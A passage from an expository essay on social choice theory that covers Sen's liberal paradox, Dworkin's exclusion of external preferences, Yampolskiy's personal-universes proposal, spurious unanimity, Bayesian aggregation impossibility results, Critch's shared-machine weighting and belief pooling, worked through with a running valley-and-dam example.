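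Robert Nozick avoided the circle differently. He thought people should exercise their rights first, and that a group ranking should apply only to the remaining choices. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura developed a version of this idea in *Individual Rights Revisited* (1992) and argued that Sen's formulation often clashes with the ordinary meaning of a right. They describe rights with a game form, which lists the actions open to each person and the outcome of every combination of actions. The lewd reader's right is then permission to read or not to read, which doesn't require the group to rank anything. This is probably closer to how legal rights work, but it still leaves the two men with an outcome that both like less than another.

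*The impossibility of a Paretian republican* (List, 2004) finds a version of the paradox in another account of freedom, Philip Pettit's republican theory, which defines freedom as security from other people's arbitrary power. Mapping Ignorance reports a later result by the philosopher Hun Chung, who allowed people to describe the same events in different ways and found that individual rights could still conflict with the Pareto principle. *Constitutional and Liberal Rights* (Mueller, 1996) is more reassuring, arguing that if the members of a community agree on a constitution and choose the right actions to protect, such conflicts will be unlikely and will do little harm when they do occur. This is easier to believe about novels than about sex or religion, since few people care more about a neighbour's reading than about their own.

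### Leaving out preferences about other people

If meddling causes the problem, perhaps the group should ignore meddlesome preferences. Sometimes a person's ranking is enough to identify them. The prude's first and third choices differ only in whether the lewd reader reads the book, and his first and second differ only in whether he reads it himself. The gap between first and third includes the gap between first and second, so he must care more about the other man's reading than about his own. By the same reasoning, the lewd reader cares more about whether the prude reads the book than about whether he reads it himself.

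Julian Blau proposed in 1975 to relax one of Sen's conditions when people meddle in this way. But knowing that both men are meddling doesn't settle which condition to relax. The group can suspend their rights and follow their agreement, which keeps the book from the lewd reader, or it can disregard their agreement, in which case he reads it. *The Distribution of Rights in Society* describes both Blau's and Gibbard's proposals as not completely satisfactory and offers another, which it says also has deficiencies.

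The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin had a more general reason for disregarding such preferences. He distinguished a personal preference, which is for one's own enjoyment of some good or opportunity, from an external preference, which is about what other people should get. A white applicant might favour a law school that excludes black students because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. Dworkin thought utilitarians should count only personal preferences. Applied to the book, with the same numbers as before, this reverses the result:

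| | Prude reads it | Lewd reader reads it | Nobody reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude, about his own reading | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prude, about the other's reading | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Lewd reader, about his own reading | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lewd reader, about the other's reading | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of personal preferences | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of all preferences | 1 | −1 | 0 |

So Dworkin's rule preserves liberty but violates the Pareto principle, because it gives the book to the lewd reader against the wishes of both men.

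Dworkin argued that counting external preferences is double counting, because a person's chances then depend on what others want for themselves and also on how much they like or respect him. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving these preferences out is undercounting, and fails to show equal respect to the people who hold them. Chang objects that Dworkin's charge is circular, because counting them looks like double counting only to someone who has already decided that they shouldn't count. He still supports excluding them, arguing that utilitarians start from equal concern for everyone and that a preference favouring some people over others conflicts with that.

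A stronger reason, I think most readers will feel, is what happens to unpopular minorities.

Bernard Williams imagined a small group whose mere presence disgusts a prejudiced majority. Suppose expelling one member would lower that person's utility by 500 units and raise each bigot's by 1. The sum of utilities would then favor expulsion if there were at least 501 bigots. Giving external preferences a tenth of their weight raises that number to 5,001, but the sum would still favor expulsion if the majority were large enough, so Chang wants to exclude these preferences completely.

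Complete exclusion also removes preferences that aren't meddling. Dworkin would leave out altruistic preferences, and even a person's wish to consume less so that others can have more. Chang objects that a planner who followed this rule would treat the time environmentalists spend on recycling as a distortion and try to reduce it. He would count people's moral views about how to run their own lives, and exclude only their views about how others should run theirs. He would also let unanimous agreement override the exclusion, so in his version the prude reads the book.

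Cara's attachment to the river is difficult to place in this scheme. It isn't about her own enjoyment, because she would mind the loss even after moving away, and it isn't about how other people live either. Chang notes that Dworkin never says what counts as a good, and suggests he may have meant only a person's own sensory or physical experiences. If so, the unit that Cara loses with the river itself drops out of the sum. This could change the decision, since the dam's total value was −0.41 when the chance of the fish dying was 0.39, and without that unit it would be 0.59. Excluding the prude's preference protects another man's private life, but the river is no more Ada's private business than Cara's, so excluding Cara's preference only gives Ada a better chance of getting her dam.

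### Preferences a person does not want counted

Sen suggested that people might not want some of their own preferences to count. The lewd reader may relish the prude struggling through the book and still think that what the prude reads is none of his business. If he doesn't want that preference to count, the two men no longer have a unanimous preference for the group to follow, and the lewd reader reads the book himself. Only one of them has to do this to break the circle, and he doesn't have to change his tastes. Sen called the version of the Pareto principle that counts only the preferences people want counted the conditional Pareto principle.

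Chang doubts that this is a separate solution. If the lewd reader turns down the swap on principle, then all things considered he prefers not to make it, so the ordinary Pareto principle never applied. On the definition of preference used here, Chang is right. Sen meant something narrower, closer to what a person desires or what would make him happy. His point still matters when adding up data on people's desires, because the data may include desires that people would not want anyone to act on. In *Rights*, Sen (1996) says the paradox bears on how we interpret "preference" and "unanimity", and on how people form their preferences when their lives are interdependent.

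This works only if somebody has the scruple. Two committed meddlers, each happy to have all his preferences counted, are back where they started.

### A universe for each person

The prude and the lewd reader still live in the same world, so one could argue that they haven't separated enough. In *Personal Universes*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) takes separation about as far as it can go. He divides the problem of aligning AI with human values into learning what each person values, combining those values, and building a system that acts on the result. He assumes that someone will solve the first part, and thinks the second is probably impossible without sacrificing some people's interests. To avoid combining values, he proposes that a superintelligent AI run a separate simulated universe for each person and keep adjusting it to that person's values.

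People could live in these universes as software copies of their minds, or keep their bodies and let robots look after them. They could undo actions they regretted. A user could choose to be a king or a slave, or to live somewhere dangerous, and the other inhabitants could be characters with no experiences of their own.

In the valley, this looks like a great improvement. Ada gets a dam and healthy fish, which she values at 6. Ben gets the same in his own universe, which he values at 4, and Cara keeps her river, which she values at 0. The total is 10, whereas the highest possible total with one valley is 7, if they build the dam and the fish survive. They also don't have to estimate the chance of the fish dying, because the AI can decide that the fish live.

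Yampolskiy claims that his scheme is strictly better for every possible agent except those who value making other people's worlds fit them less well. It isn't clear whether this exception covers the prude. He wants the lewd reader not to read a certain book, but he doesn't want the reader to be dissatisfied as such, and would be delighted if the man lost interest in it. If the exception covers only people who want others to be less satisfied for its own sake, it excludes the prude, and the claim is false of him, since the lewd reader now has a whole universe in which to read what he likes. If it covers anyone whose wishes would leave somebody else less satisfied, it includes a great many people, such as a mother who wants her son to stop drinking when he would rather carry on.

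Sen's circle also remains when people get separate universes. If each man had his own universe and his own copy of the book, both would still prefer the prude's universe to be the one where somebody reads it. The scheme leaves each man in charge of his own universe, so it gives priority to liberty, as Nozick did. Someone who found that answer unsatisfactory before has no new reason to accept it.

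### What stays shared

The universes would run on computers in the physical world, or base reality. Yampolskiy acknowledges that people with extreme preferences might try to sabotage the base reality or other universes. He expects the base reality to be easier to secure once most people and their complicated preferences have left it. He also lists as a concern how the superintelligence running it would avoid conflict when allocating resources to the universes.

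This brings back the problem the scheme was supposed to avoid. Energy and computing power that go to Ada's universe can't also go to Ben's. Yampolskiy cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that our galactic supercluster has enough energy for trillions of simulated universes, which would make shortages less pressing. But he also quotes a description of the idea in which an infinite number of beings enjoy an infinite amount of utility, which no finite supply could support. Someone has to decide how much each person gets, whether a person who makes ten copies of himself gets ten shares, and what to do with the physical valley. Those decisions require an aggregation rule, which would have the same difficulties as the existing ones.

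People who want each other's company have to share a universe as well as hardware. Yampolskiy would let two or more users live in one universe if they can agree on a set of values, though he accepts that it would fit each of them less well. He also wants them to have a "divorce" option, which is again a right to leave, but with moving made much easier. But if Ada's main wish is to live with Ben and he leaves, no universe can give her what she wanted. The AI could supply an imitation of Ben that never leaves, but this would satisfy Ada only if she just wanted the experience of his company.

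The same goes for a doctor who wants to cure people. The patients in her universe all recover, but if they have no experiences, nobody was ever ill. If they do have experiences, she can really help them, but then they have interests of their own, and a user who wants to be a cruel king has real victims. Yampolskiy leaves for further study how the difference between a "fake" world and a "real" one would affect people's psychology and well-being. That isn't the whole question for the doctor, because she could feel perfectly well and still not be doing what she set out to do.

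Personal universes suit preferences about one's own experiences. Someone who wants to climb mountains without risking death, and doesn't care whether the mountains are made of rock, could do so in one. Yampolskiy allows that personal universes might be one part of a more complex solution, and using them for preferences like these seems reasonable.

For everyone else, Yampolskiy also thinks it would probably be desirable to "forget", by some technological means, that they are not in the base reality, so that they don't come to feel that nothing outside their own minds exists. The scheme would then change people's beliefs as well as give them separate outcomes. It would also make the right to leave harder to use, since a person who doesn't know she is in a simulation can't ask to come out. Yampolskiy suggests judging the quality of a universe partly by asking users to watch recordings of themselves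 from outside it, but they could do that only if they were first told they were in a simulation.

Suppose Cara enters her universe and forgets doing so, and the AI then dams the real river to power the computers. She walks along a simulated bank every morning, glad because she thinks the valley voted her way. If she had agreed beforehand to forget, that would affect whether anyone had wronged her. But she still wants the real river to run free, and she has stopped objecting only because she believes it does.

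## Unanimity that rests on opposed beliefs and tastes

In her simulated valley, Cara stopped objecting to the dam because she was wrong about what had happened to the river. Mistaken beliefs can also make people agree when nobody has deceived them. Two people may prefer the same option because they expect opposite things from it, and the Pareto principle then requires the group to prefer it too.

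### A duel and a bridge

Gilboa and colleagues describe two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel at dawn, though either can back down. The loser dies. Each man values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and losing at −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. At exactly 85%, each man's expected utility from the duel is:

0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10

Both men therefore prefer to fight. But one will win and the other will lose, so their utilities will add up to 1 − 5 = −4. They can both expect a gain only because their estimated chances of winning add up to 1.7.

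Adding the utilities assumes a common scale, but the problem doesn't depend on that assumption. Each man gains from this duel only if his chance of winning is above 5/6. They can't both have a chance that high, so at least one of them is badly wrong about his chances. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that society shouldn't use the men's agreement to justify the duel, not that the duel should be stopped.

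Mongin calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity, and his main example is a bridge. L is a poor country with old crafts, gentle farming and a peaceful way of life. T, across the river, is growing fast and has damaged its own traditions and environment. An international organisation will pay for a bridge once the people of L agree to it. One group in L expects products and techniques from T to flood in and destroy the traditional way of life, which the group considers backward. Everyone else values that way of life and expects the bridge to bring a little convenience without changing it, because they think L is too small to interest T's businesses. Both groups want the bridge, but Mongin argues that the organisation shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to pay for it.

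More cases are easy to construct. Suppose Ada puts the chance of rain on the first of May at 60%, Cara puts it at 40%, and neither thinks the rain is related to whether the fish die. They compare building the dam only if it rains that day with building it only if it stays dry. When the chance of the fish dying is 0.2, the dam is worth 5.2 to Ada and −4 to Cara.

| | Build if it rains | Build if it stays dry |
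|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.6 × 5.2 = 3.12 | 0.4 × 5.2 = 2.08 |
| Cara | 0.4 × (−4) = −1.6 | 0.6 × (−4) = −2.4 |

Ada and Cara both prefer to build if it rains, Ada because she thinks this makes the dam more likely and Cara because she thinks it makes the dam less likely. Mongin shows that in Savage's framework, any two people who have different beliefs and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways will agree in this way about infinitely many pairs of options.

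### Why one group belief cannot fit everyone

Suppose the valley wants a group ranking that obeys the Pareto principle and ranks options by expected utility, using one set of probabilities and one utility function for the whole group. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser published an impossibility theorem about this in 1979, and Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, proved a version for Savage's framework. A simplified form of the argument takes three steps.

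First, the Pareto principle leads to a weighted sum, as in Harsanyi's theorem, except that each person's expected utility now uses that person's own beliefs. With Ada as 1 and Cara as 2, and leaving out the constant:

W(*a*) = *w*₁EU₁(*a*) + *w*₂EU₂(*a*)

Now suppose the valley promises to repair Ada's roof if it rains on the first of May, and the repair is worth 1 unit to her and nothing to Cara. Ada puts the chance of rain at 0.6, so the promise adds 0.6 to her expected utility and 0.6 × *w*₁ to the group's total. The group is also supposed to have its own probability of rain, *r*. A guaranteed repair would add *w*₁ to the group's total, so a repair that depends on rain must add *r* × *w*₁. These two amounts must be equal, so *r* is 0.6 unless Ada's weight is zero.

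The same argument applies to something that only Cara cares about. She puts the chance of rain at 0.4, so *r* is 0.4 unless her weight is zero. Since *r* can't equal both values, the group has to give one of the two people no weight.

The same reasoning applies to every event and to groups of any size, so everyone with a positive weight must have the same beliefs. If no two members have the same beliefs, only one person can have a positive weight, and that person's tastes determine the group's. If the group must also prefer whatever is better for someone and worse for nobody, all the weights must be positive, so no such ranking exists when beliefs differ.

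Even a single unanimous preference can force the group to give one person almost no weight. Suppose the group adopts the first duellist's belief that he has an 85% chance of winning. If his utility has weight 1 and the other man's has weight *w*, the duel is worth 0.1 − 4.1*w* to the group. To rank the duel above no duel, as the Pareto principle requires, the group must give the second man less than 1/41 of the first man's weight.

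The argument works only if each person cares about something the others don't, a condition called independence of tastes. If Ada and Cara had the same tastes, they would value the roof equally, and the group could use a weighted average of 0.6 and 0.4 as its probability of rain. If they had the same beliefs, Harsanyi's theorem would apply unchanged. The conflict arises when people differ in both tastes and beliefs.

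### Imprecise beliefs

Beliefs vaguer than Ada's exact 0.6 may be easier to reconcile. Eric Danan and colleagues studied people who consider several sets of probabilities plausible, and who count one option as at least as good as another only if it is so under all of them. They showed in 2016 that a group of such people can obey the Pareto principle and give everyone a positive weight, as long as at least one set of probabilities is plausible to everyone. If Ben thinks the chance of the fish dying is between 0.3 and 0.6, and Ada thinks it is between 0.5 and 0.8, the group can use the range from 0.5 to 0.6.

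This way out is narrower than it looks. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, a paper first circulated in August 2025, allows plausibility to come in degrees. Each set of probabilities *p* gets a number *c*(*p*), which is zero for the most plausible ones and higher for the less plausible. A person counts option *f* as at least as good as option *g* if, for every *p*,

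EU*ₚ*(*f*) + *c*(*p*) ≥ EU*ₚ*(*g*)

where EU*ₚ* is the expected utility calculated with *p*. A far-fetched *p* has a large *c*(*p*), so it rarely prevents a preference. Nakamura proves that if tastes are independent, the Pareto principle still forces the group to ignore somebody unless everyone shares a *most* plausible set of probabilities. If Ada finds 0.50 most plausible and Ben finds 0.51 most plausible, the group has to ignore one of them, even if each thinks the other's figure is almost as good. The theorem lets the group's preferences be incomplete and even intransitive, so relaxing those requirements doesn't help. Nakamura leaves open whether a reasonable weakening of the Pareto principle would.

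Imprecise beliefs can even create spurious unanimity between people with identical beliefs. Leo Kurata and Nakamura imagine two politicians, Ann and Bob, comparing a reform with the status quo, which both value at 0. The reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70 in one state of the world, and Ann −70 and Bob 30 in the other. Both consider any probability from 0.2 to 0.8 plausible for the first state. If its probability is 0.8, the reform is worth 24 − 14 = 10 to Ann, so she can't conclude that the status quo is at least as good. Bob can't either, because the reform is worth 10 to him if the probability is 0.2.

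The reform's utilities add up to −40 in both states. This counts against the seemingly reasonable principle that a group shouldn't endorse the status quo as at least as good as the reform if none of its members can. Kurata and Nakamura show that if a group always follows this principle, one person's tastes end up deciding everything, unless all the people the group gives weight to have the same precise probabilities.

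### Whether the reasons for an agreement matter

The impossibility theorem doesn't determine which requirement to give up. Most writers would keep expected utility for the group and drop the Pareto principle, on the grounds that a group should be as rational as its members. Mongin has a more direct argument, which doesn't assume that the group should maximise expected utility. It concerns an observer who is judging which option would be better for a society, and it has three premises:

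1. The observer must have reasons for ranking one option above another.
2. People's preferences between the options are not, by themselves, such a reason.
3. The observer's reasons may come only from people's preferences and their own reasons for them.

Few people would dispute the first premise. To support the second, Mongin points out that his preference for a book over gymnastics doesn't show that he should read instead of exercising, or that the public should spend more on libraries. He sees no reason for this to change if everybody shares the taste. The third premise expresses the individualism behind the Pareto principle, since it doesn't allow the observer to add their own values.

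The observer must therefore rely on people's reasons. In L these reasons conflict, because one group wants the bridge because it expects the bridge to end the old way of life, while the other wants it on the understanding that the old way of life will survive. The observer would need a principle for choosing between them, and the third premise doesn't allow one. So the agreement doesn't oblige the observer to favour the bridge or to oppose it.

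A defender of unanimity can reject the second premise by arguing that the people of L have a right to decide what happens in their country, and that nobody normally asks voters to have the same reasons. A government that refused to carry out a unanimous decision until everyone's reasons matched would hardly be democratic. Mongin accepts much of this. He thinks spurious unanimity is probably a problem for the principle of democratic sovereignty, but not a serious enough one to call the principle into question. But he distinguishes this principle, which is about what people decide, from the Pareto principle, which is about what they prefer.

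The defender's reply is right about authority. If L votes for the bridge, its government has a strong reason to build it. But an outside funder deciding whether the bridge is a good use of money should find out which group is right about T's businesses, because if the first group is right, the second is asking for something it will hate.

Mongin also applies his argument to cases where nobody is uncertain. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will destroy L's traditional way of life and make poor people's lives more convenient. Cynics want the traditions destroyed but don't want the poor to become better off, because they might then demand more political power. Sentimentalists want to help the poor but would prefer to keep the traditions. Each group thinks the effect it wants outweighs the one it doesn't, so both support the bridge. Mongin thinks the observer still has no reason to endorse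 it.

This is less convincing. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, compare two exchanges that look formally identical. In one, Alice swaps her banana for Bob's apple because she prefers apples and he prefers bananas. In the other, Ann and Bill bet a dollar each on next year's oil price because she thinks it will probably go above $100 a barrel and he thinks it probably won't. Alice and Bob have opposite reasons for trading, but tastes can't be mistaken, so the trade makes both better off by their own standards. Ann and Bill, however, can't both be right about oil. The bridge, unlike the fruit, is shared, so the cynics and the sentimentalists each have to accept something they dislike. But they know exactly what they are accepting, and neither group will later find that it was wrong. Opposed reasons undermine an agreement most when some of them are beliefs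 that can't all be true.

### Agreement about the probabilities

One response is to disregard people's preferences about uncertain options and apply the Pareto principle only to final outcomes. The economist Peter Hammond and others have defended this view. This approach gives the group a utility function but doesn't settle which probabilities to use. Critics also object that outcomes are never really final. A valley with a dam and healthy fish, for example, still has an uncertain future.

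Gilboa and colleagues (2004) keep the principle only for options where everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome, such as deciding about the dam with a fair coin. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, the group must be too. They prove that a group that maximises expected utility meets this condition exactly when its utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions (plus a constant) and its probabilities are a weighted sum of the members' probabilities.

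The part about utility is Harsanyi's theorem again. The part about probabilities is more surprising, since the condition involves no event whose probability is in dispute. Suppose every member gives an event a probability of one half but the group gives it more, and the group prefers outcome *x* to outcome *y*. One option delivers *x* if the event happens and *y* if it doesn't, and the other does the reverse. Every member sees both options as an even chance of *x* or *y*, and is indifferent between them. The group prefers the first, and this violates the condition. So the group must accept a probability of one half whenever all its members do, and the rest of the proof extends this to the weighted sum.

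The theorem allows zero or negative weights, so it doesn't by itself rule out a dictator. Making all the weights positive requires stronger conditions. With equal weights, the group puts the first duellist's chance of winning at 0.5, the average of 0.85 and 0.15. The average utility of the duel is −2 whoever wins, so the group prefers no duel. Howard Raiffa had noticed in 1968 that a panel of experts could all prefer one option while their average probabilities and utilities favoured another, and he thought the option favoured by the averages was the right one.

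Averaging can also overturn agreements that are less obviously foolish than the duel. Suppose L has equal numbers of modernisers and traditionalists with the following values, where no bridge is worth 0 to both:

| | T's businesses move in | Little changes | Chance that they move in | Expected utility of the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modernisers | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Traditionalists | −5 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.7 |

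The average chance that T's businesses move in is 0.475. The bridge's average utility is −1.5 if they do and 1 if they don't, so its expected utility for the group is about −0.19. The group therefore turns it down, although everybody wants it.

### Ruling out bets

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler propose a milder restriction, which they call no-betting Pareto. Under it, a change counts as an improvement if everyone affected prefers it given their actual beliefs, and if they would all still prefer it under at least one shared set of probabilities.

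Ann and Bill's bet fails the second condition. Each stakes a dollar and the winner takes both, so Ann gains only if the chance of expensive oil is above one half, and Bill gains only if it is below one half. The duel fails too, because the first man gains only if his chance of winning is above 5/6, and the other man gains only if that chance is below 1/6.

People with very different beliefs can still agree to a trade that doesn't depend on their disagreement. Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose the initial $1 million if it doesn't. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success but doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry thinks it has a 30% chance, and offers to put up the $1 million for half of the profit. By his estimate, he gains 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million on average. Agnes would want the deal even if she shared his estimate, because she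 risks none of her own money.

L's bridge passes this test. If everyone held the traditionalists' belief that the chance of T's businesses moving in is 0.05, the bridge would be worth 1.05 to the modernisers and 0.7 to the traditionalists. But this depends on the modernisers welcoming a little extra convenience. Suppose instead that they valued the convenience at −1, because it would prolong the old way of life by making it more bearable. On their own beliefs, the bridge would still be worth 1.7 to them, so they would still want it. But they would gain only if the chance of T's businesses moving in were above 1/3, while the traditionalists would gain only if it were below 1/6. No shared belief would then make both groups gain, so the bridge would fail the test.

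A regulator can check the second condition without knowing what anyone believes. Gilboa and colleagues prove that a suitable shared belief exists exactly when, for every way of weighting the people affected, there is some state in which the change raises the weighted sum of their utilities. The duel fails because, with equal weights, its sum is −4 in both states. With the values in the table, the bridge passes because everyone gains if little changes. They suggest that regulators might use a test like this for large financial deals, especially between pension funds and other institutions that manage people's savings.

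Passing the test is weak evidence that a change is good. The shared belief only has to be possible, and if the modernisers turn out to be right about T, the bridge is worth −4.4 to the traditionalists. The belief doesn't have to resemble anyone's actual view. Gilboa and colleagues allow this on purpose, because if people's beliefs conflict, somebody is wrong, and they might all be. But they acknowledge that it makes the test sensitive to which states the model includes. Suppose the duel has an added state in which both men miss and become friends for life, which each values at 1. Neither man thinks this could happen, yet the duel now passes, because both would want it if they thought it almost certain to end that way. One remedy is to allow only weighted averages of the beliefs people actually have. The duel would then fail again, and the bridge in the table would still pass.

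### Shifting weights towards the better forecaster

The remaining option is to keep the Pareto principle in full and give up the single group belief. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties who might share a machine that acts for both, such as a couple with a household robot or two countries with a powerful AI system. They choose a policy, which determines what the machine will do after each thing it might observe. Critch shows that a policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for both parties, exactly when it maximises a weighted sum of their expected utilities, each calculated with that party's own beliefs. This is also the first step of the impossibility argument, and Critch accepts what follows from it.

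The weights then have to change as the machine learns. Before the machine observes anything, each party's expected utility is an average over the possible observations, weighted by how likely that party thinks each one is. So once the machine has made an observation *o*, the policy must maximise:

*w*₁P₁(*o*) × EU₁(given *o*) + *w*₂P₂(*o*) × EU₂(given *o*)

Each party's original weight is multiplied by the probability that party gave to what happened, so the machine does more of what the better forecaster wants.

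In Critch's example, a robot has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot starts by giving them equal weights, a red reading changes the weights to nine to one in Alice's favour. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, and splitting it scores 20, so she gets all of it. Bob gets all of it if the reading is green. Beforehand, each expects 27 from this policy, compared with 20 from an even split. Any robot that keeps its weights fixed is worse for at least one of them.

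The cake policy has the same structure as the duel. Whatever the colour, Alice's and Bob's utilities add up to 30, instead of the 40 they would get by sharing. The policy also fails the no-betting test, because Alice gains only if the chance of red is above 2/3 and Bob gains only if it is below 1/3. Critch describes the policy as a way of settling bets, and considers it an advantage that no bet remains that both parties would accept.

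The two approaches serve different purposes. Critch wants the parties to share a machine rather than build competing ones, and people are more likely to sign an agreement that looks good by their own beliefs. That is a good reason to offer Alice and Bob the bet, though it doesn't show that the bet is a good way to divide a cake. The reason is weaker when the parties are governments, which, like pension funds, would be betting with what belongs to other people.

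Critch also notes several limits of the theorem. It doesn't determine the starting weights, and a policy that ignores one party completely can be Pareto optimal. It assumes that both parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Alice knew that Bob had already seen the sensor readings, she should want his information before betting against him. The parties may also have reasons to misreport their beliefs.

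The shifts in weight can become extreme over time. Suppose Ada and Cara share such a machine with equal starting weights, and each day Ada puts the chance of rain at 0.6 and Cara puts it at 0.4. After ten straight rainy days, Ada's weight is 1.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 58, times Cara's. If the machine must then decide whether to build the dam, it will almost certainly build it. Cara agreed to this arrangement because she expected dry weather, and her wrong forecasts have left her with almost no say over the river.

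## Which beliefs the group should act on

Critch's machine keeps each person's beliefs separate. The residents could instead act on a single probability that the fish will die, without changing their own beliefs. Statisticians call this belief pooling. If their utilities count equally, the dam's total value is still 7 − 19*p*, so they build it only when the pooled probability is below about 0.37.

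### Reading beliefs off choices

The group can't pool its members' beliefs without knowing them. People may distort their answers when asked directly, so economists often infer beliefs from bets. But a bet reflects how much a person would value the winnings as well as how likely they think they are to win.

Suppose Ben lives mostly on fish, so that a sack of flour would be worth 2 units to him if the fish died and 1 if they lived. He thinks the two are equally likely. A bet that pays him *x* sacks if the fish die and *y* sacks if they live is then worth:

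½ × 2*x* + ½ × *y* = *x* + ½*y*

Someone who valued flour at 1 whether or not the fish died and put the chance of their dying at ⅔ would value the same bet at ⅔*x* + ⅓*y*. This is always two thirds of Ben's figure, so the two would make the same choice between any two bets. An observer who sees only which bets Ben chooses can't tell whether he thinks the fish will probably die or would need the flour more if they did.

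Economists call this state-dependent utility. Savage's axioms can identify a person's exact probabilities only because they pair those probabilities with a utility function that is the same in every state. Applied to Ben's bets, the axioms would give a probability of 2/3. If Ada puts the chance at 0.2, Cara at 0.35 and Ben at 0.5, the average is 0.35 and the valley builds the dam. With 2/3 in place of Ben's real belief, the average is about 0.41 and the valley doesn't build it.

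In *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, Pivato and Tchouante (2022) point out a second difficulty: the group no longer knows which utility function to count for each person. They report that for reasons like these, Yves Sprumont gave up on separating beliefs from utilities and instead aggregated people's overall preferences, keeping the full Pareto principle. The drawback is that the group's decisions no longer fit expected utility theory. A group that wants a single set of probabilities needs to know more than people's choices, so it has to ask them what they believe or know enough about their lives to correct for things like Ben's diet.

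### Averaging and multiplying

The simplest method is linear pooling, which takes a weighted average. For any event *A*:

P(*A*) = *w*₁P₁(*A*) + *w*₂P₂(*A*) + … + *w*ₙPₙ(*A*)

The weights are positive or zero and add up to one. Geometric pooling multiplies instead. For each state *s*, the group raises each person's probability to the power of that person's weight and multiplies the results:

P(*s*) = *k* × P₁(*s*)^*w*₁ × P₂(*s*)^*w*₂ × … × Pₙ(*s*)^*w*ₙ

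The constant *k* makes the group's probabilities add up to one.

The two methods differ in how they handle new evidence. Suppose Ada thinks the chance that the dam would kill the fish is 0.2 and Cara thinks it is 0.8. They then read a survey whose findings are four times as likely if the dam would kill the fish as if it wouldn't. Under Bayes' rule, each multiplies her odds by four, so Ada's rise from 1:4 to 1:1 and Cara's from 4:1 to 16:1.

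| | Before the survey | After the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Cara | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Geometric pool, equal weights | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Linear and geometric pooling both give 0.5 before the survey, and a person who started at 0.5 would move to 0.80 after reading it. Geometric pooling gives 0.80 whether the group pools before or after updating. Linear pooling gives 0.80 if the group averages first and then updates, but only 0.72 if Ada and Cara update first.

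Averaging the new beliefs ignores that Cara predicted the survey better. She gave its findings a little over twice the probability that Ada did (3.4 to 1.6). If the group shifted the weights in that proportion, to 0.68 for Cara and 0.32 for Ada, the average would be 0.80 again. The weights would then depend on everyone's past forecasts, as they did in Critch's machine. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, notes that letting the weights depend only on people's current beliefs doesn't solve the problem, unless one person gets all the weight.

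Dietrich uses a version of the duel to show that the order of updating and averaging can change a decision. Both men value winning at 1, but the first values losing at −5, while the second, who is reckless, values it at 0. Averaged across the two men, a win for the first is worth 0.5 and a win for the second is worth −2. The second man wins if he is stronger or has a better weapon.

| | First man stronger | Second man stronger | Second man has a better weapon |
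|---|---|---|---|
| First man's beliefs | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Second man's beliefs | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The duel is worth −0.75 on the men's average beliefs, so the group opposes it. Then both men learn that the second man has no better weapon. If the group averages their original beliefs and then updates the average, the first man's chance of winning is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, and the duel is worth about 0.08. If each man updates first, their beliefs are 0.94 and 0.5, which average to 0.72 and make the duel worth −0.19. So a group that had planned to fight if there was no better weapon would drop the plan on learning that there was none. A group that averages beliefs this way can't stick to its plans, and somebody who controls when news comes out can manipulate it. With geometric pooling, the first man's chance is 0.80 whether the group pools before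 or after updating.

Dietrich proves that when there are at least three states, a group can avoid this problem only by adding up its members' utilities and pooling their beliefs geometrically. The result requires the group to maximise expected utility and to update by Bayes' rule on whatever everyone learns. The group's preferences must also vary continuously with its members', and it must respect unanimity at least when all the members have the same beliefs about everything.

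Geometric pooling has drawbacks of its own. If one person with a positive weight gives a state zero probability, the group must too. The result also depends on how finely the group divides the possibilities. Suppose the fish could survive either in the new lake or upstream. Ada, who thinks they will probably survive, splits her 0.8 into 0.72 for the lake and 0.08 for upstream, while Cara splits her 0.2 into 0.02 and 0.18. The geometric averages are 0.12 for each way of surviving and 0.4 for dying. These sum to 0.64, so the group's probability that the fish die is 0.4/0.64, or about 0.63. It was 0.5 before they split survival into two cases, even though neither woman has changed her mind about the fish's chances. Linear pooling gives 0.5 with or without the split.

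### When people know different things

Dietrich's condition concerns information that everyone receives. But people often have information that others lack, and pooling their beliefs can then go wrong even when they all report the same probability.

Mongin makes this point with an urn of black and white balls. Suppose 5% are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately, and put it back. An observer who saw neither ball wants to know whether the number of white balls drawn was even (zero or two).

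Suppose both people drew white. Each reasons that the number is even only if the other also drew white, so each puts the chance at 0.05. The linear and geometric pools of their estimates are both 0.05. But anyone who had drawn black would have said 0.95, so the observer can work out that both balls were white and that the number is certainly even.

Pooling these figures fails in the other cases too. If both people drew black, they both say 0.95, but the right answer is again 1. If one drew white and the other black, equal weights give 0.5, but the right answer is 0. In every case the observer can find the answer by inferring what each person saw. The two people could do the same if they heard each other's figures, and would then revise their own beliefs.

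Mongin concludes that a group doesn't have to accept a probability judgement just because all its members make it. He also uses the urn against Hammond's view that the group should apply the Pareto principle only to final outcomes. Some supporters of this view say it saves the group from finding out people's preferences about uncertain options, but those preferences can reveal what people believe, and so what they have seen.

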